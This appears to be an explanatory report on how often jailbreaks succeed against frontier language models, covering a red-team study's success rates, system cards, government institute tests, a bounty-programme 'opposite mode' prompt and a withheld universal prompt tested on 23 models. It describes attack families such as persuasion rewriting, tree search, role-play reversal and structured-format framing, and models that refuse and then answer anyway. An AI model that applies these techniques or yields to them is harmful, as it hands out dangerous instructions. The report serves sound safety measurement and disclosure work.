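The red-team study with the five-judge panel, first published in June 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) later extended it to Fable 5.1. The study used 7,826 harmful requests and four kinds of attack.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
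| Six fixed transformations | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
| Repeated rewriting | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | Not run |
| Tree search | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |

A fixed transformation, such as encoding the text, makes the same change to every request. In the persuasion attack, a second model rewrites each request once without seeing any reply. The last two attacks are adaptive. Repeated rewriting revises one prompt after each refusal, while tree search tries several versions at once and drops the weak ones.

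Franco did not test instruction reversal or API-style framing by name. One of the study's six transformations uses a well-known early persona, which is partly an override, but the main results combine all six.

The percentages make the fixed transformations look weaker than they were, because each request counts six times in that row. At most 80 of the 7,826 requests (1.0%) succeeded against Opus 4.8 under at least one transformation, still well below the 8.5% for tree search. The results don't include a success rate for the plain requests, so they don't show how much any of the attacks raised it.

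A single prompt can still work without feedback. One-shot persuasion did almost as well as tree search on Fable 5.1, perhaps because it produces new text for each request, as did the rewriting attacks that got past Prompt-Guard. The near-zero results for fixed text therefore don't reliably predict how well newly written reversal prompts will work.

Part of the difference between the models comes from how often they replied. In the persuasion and tree-search attacks, Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76.4% and Fable 5 in 56.1%. Among the attempts that returned text, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 12.1% on Fable 5.1 and 9.7% on Fable 5. Franco treats an empty reply as the model declining to engage, but a guard classifier could also cause one.

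The persuasion results differ much more, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% of the attempts that drew a reply. Fable 5.1 therefore seems worse than its predecessor at resisting persuasion, but Franco used a newer attacker model against it. He argues that this cannot explain the whole gap, partly because the two Fable models did equally well against tree search once empty replies were excluded. His figures for that comparison, 9.7% and 12.1%, are not quite equal.

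The measured success rate also depends on how many of the five judges must agree. With four votes required, the rate for persuasion and tree search together was 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1. Requiring all five votes cut these to 1.37% and 4.11%. When one vote was enough, the rate was higher on Opus 4.8 (10.39%) than on Fable 5.1 (9.91%). Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule.

Franco read a random sample of the replies that all five judges had marked as harmful in the persuasion attack on Fable 5.1. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, and most of these then supplied what the request asked for. A model can therefore refuse and then answer without being told to. Franco warns that judges must read whole replies, because the opening can suggest the wrong verdict.

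### What developers report

Developers publish a system card with each major model that describes its capabilities and the safety tests they ran. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two kinds of jailbreak test, both run on the model without its production safeguards. The first uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI had attacker models write these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that had not supplied any of Astra's training data.

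Astra refused more often than its predecessors, but OpenAI notes that the earlier models were bound to do badly because the prompts were designed to defeat them. A new model with the same general weaknesses could also score better, because the attackers had not tuned the prompts to it. Half of the prompts came from a separate attacker, which helps show whether the training works against unfamiliar attacks but does not remove this advantage.

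In the second test, attackers converse with the model and adapt to its replies. The model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts. This is a demanding standard when n is large, because even a small chance of an attack succeeding adds up. Astra improved on earlier models on this test too.

OpenAI's December 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.2 used prompts more like those on public forums. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests, using an adaptation of the StrongREJECT test. It first removed examples that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely, so the scores are a poor measure of how often a typical public jailbreak works. Some of the apparent failures were also grading errors. OpenAI does not mention reversal or API-style framing in its description of either test.

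Astra's card has a clearer result for instruction override. The model resisted 99.99% of the time in tests where a user tried to override instructions from the developer or the system. This is consistent with the small effect of override in the tests by Niloy and Rahaman and in the MLCommons benchmark. However, the tests in Astra's card cover only conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, and an override that asks for forbidden content may not involve such a conflict.

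Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 covers the model and its safeguards together. Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, though less serious ones may exist. It also gave the cybersecurity classifiers a wide safety margin, so they block some harmless requests.

This is compatible with the 1,282 successful attacks that Franco counted on Fable 5.1, since most of them were on other subjects. Persuasion and tree search together succeeded on 1.2% of attempts for cybersecurity requests, compared with 8.2% overall. The classifiers may account for some of that difference, but safety training may too. The cybersecurity rate on Opus 4.8 was 9.2%.

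According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos. A tester with access to both could measure how much the extra safeguards add by sending each product the same reversal prompts on those subjects.

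### Tests by government institutes and other outsiders

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release. It mainly looks for universal jailbreaks and records how long its experts take to find one. That time rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. AISI still found some weakness in every system it tested.

The Decoder reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had flagged for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

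These times come from experts who may have far more access than an ordinary user. For an earlier test of biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, model versions without some of their guardrails, and access to the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off some protections so that testers could examine the others separately. An outsider without this help would probably need longer, but someone who copies a finished jailbreak needs almost no time.

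In February 2026, AISI also introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. Tests like these can show that a determined expert can bypass a system's defenses even when fixed prompts rarely succeed. They don't give separate success rates for reversal or API-style prompts, because the testers use whatever works.

FAR.AI compared four leading models and found no universal jailbreaks for the latest Anthropic and OpenAI models, but hundreds for the flagship models from Google and SpaceXAI.

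### An "opposite" prompt in a bounty programme

Mozilla founded 0DIN in 2024 to pay researchers who report weaknesses in AI models. One of its public summaries, *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Opposite-Legal Conditional Mode Flip" Tactic*, describes a prompt that told models to switch into an "opposite" mode. The models then gave detailed instructions for illegal activities. 0DIN lists 11 affected models from six companies, including GPT-4o, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

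The case shows that a prompt with an element of reversal worked on several commercial products, but not how often, because the public summary gives no success rate or baseline. The prompt also used role-play and strict formatting demands, so the case does not isolate the effect of the reversal. 0DIN categorises the prompt as "Opposite World", which means a fictional setting with inverted rules or ethics. That category is looser than asking a model to reverse its own refusal, and closer to the forum prompts that Shen and colleagues labelled "Opposite".

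0DIN rated the severity as low but gave the prompt a social impact score of Level 3, "Significant Risk", which covers content that could endanger public safety, such as instructions for making illegal drugs.

The researcher disclosed the prompt on 5 August 2025, and 0DIN published the summary on 29 July 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the disclosure, so someone must have tested the prompt again and added that model to the list. Many of the 11 models were old when the summary was published, and it does not show whether their successors are vulnerable.

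0DIN also tried the jailbreaks in its catalogue on successive Claude models and found that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The trend agrees with Franco's results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but the Fable 5 count is incomplete because 0DIN lost access to the model during testing. The figures are also counts rather than rates, and a catalogue of older jailbreaks tends to favour newer models.

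### One withheld prompt on 23 models

In September 2026, an independent researcher published an account of a universal jailbreak but withheld the prompt. The researcher had planned to open-source a tool for generating examples of misbehaving AI agents, and the prompt started as part of that tool. A few hours' work turned the prompt into a template that could take any harmful request.

The researcher tested the prompt on 23 models from seven providers with 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies using StrongREJECT's rubric, and only a perfect score counted as a success. The prompt succeeded on 84% to 100% of requests with the nine most vulnerable models. It never succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 5, but it worked on all 179 requests with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

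Where possible, the researcher ran each model with its reasoning mode off or at its lowest setting, and again with it set to high. The effect of changing the setting varied widely.

| Model | Little or no reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.1% | 0% |
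| Grok 4 Fast | 17.3% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.6% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |

Kimi K3 explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak in at least 86% of its reasoning traces and never complied when reasoning was on. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to use the extra reasoning to work out a more detailed harmful answer. Reasoning gives a model a chance to notice a jailbreak, but its response presumably depends on its training.

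The researcher also sent the requests without the jailbreak. Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179 plain requests, mostly by presenting the information as public knowledge, but answered none when they were placed in the jailbreak template.

Filters outside the model explain some of the results. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 returned empty replies to 114 of the 179 jailbreak prompts with reasoning off and to all 179 with reasoning on. Grok's filters blocked 30% to 41% of the plain requests but none of the jailbreak prompts, so the template evidently got past them. Readers can't tell from an empty reply what blocked the response, and some providers may return a short refusal instead.

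About 1% of the replies counted as successes opened with a refusal, compared with a fifth in Franco's sample. The prompts were different, but StrongREJECT may also have lowered the figure by giving low scores to replies that refuse and then answer.

One component of this prompt was a structured data format, which makes it relevant to API-style framing. The researcher removed the six components one at a time. Five made a difference on at least one model, and their importance varied between models. The public account does not identify which components these results refer to, so the format's contribution is unknown. Removing a component also shortened the prompt, which could itself have affected the results.

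The researcher recommends testing guards on many structured formats, since these appear to cause errors in some classifiers. A guard should classify the same content the same way whether it is in JSON or prose.

### How researchers disclose jailbreaks

Software researchers usually report a flaw to the vendor privately and wait for a fix before they publish. Starting in September 2025, the researcher who tested 23 models tried to do the same, but had to contact each developer separately. Some developers had no channel for jailbreak reports, and others set overlapping conditions that were hard to reconcile.

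Some developers fixed the weakness, while others released new models that still had it. Later Grok models resisted the prompt much better than Grok 4 had in late 2025, but the researcher could not confirm that this was a response to the report. Open-weight models are harder to fix because the developer cannot change copies that people have already downloaded, though it can train a safer successor.

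In the published account, the researcher named the general techniques but did not explain how the prompt used them, and removed technical details from the sample replies. The researcher argued that publishing this much was safe enough because every technique was already public, and that defenders and policymakers needed to know the results. The researcher sent the full prompt to the affected developers who could be reached. AI safety institutes and affected developers can apply for an unredacted version by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

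Others publish different amounts of detail. 0DIN publishes a short summary and sells access to the full prompts, variants and detection signatures. Franco prints some of the harmful requests and the first words of the replies, but cuts the replies off before any usable content. The MLCommons team keeps its attacks secret.

Withholding a prompt makes misuse harder, but it also prevents others from repeating the test. They cannot check whether the prompt uses reversal, whether a simpler version works as well, or whether a developer's fix blocks anything beyond the exact text. Publishing the number of attempts, the baseline and the scoring rules would not answer these questions, but it would make the success rate easier to interpret.

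Researchers and developers also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Soon after Fable 5's release, a hacker claimed to have broken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Poireault reports that one jailbreak technique for Fable 5 led to US export controls. When the model returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block, along with an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreak severity.

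A shared scale would help developers decide which reports to handle first. In September 2025, AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far disclosure methods from computer security could work for AI safeguards. The researcher behind the 23-model test has suggested a central body that would pass reports to all affected developers. Such a body could also run withheld prompts and publish results for each feature, such as reversal or a fixed format, without releasing the prompts.
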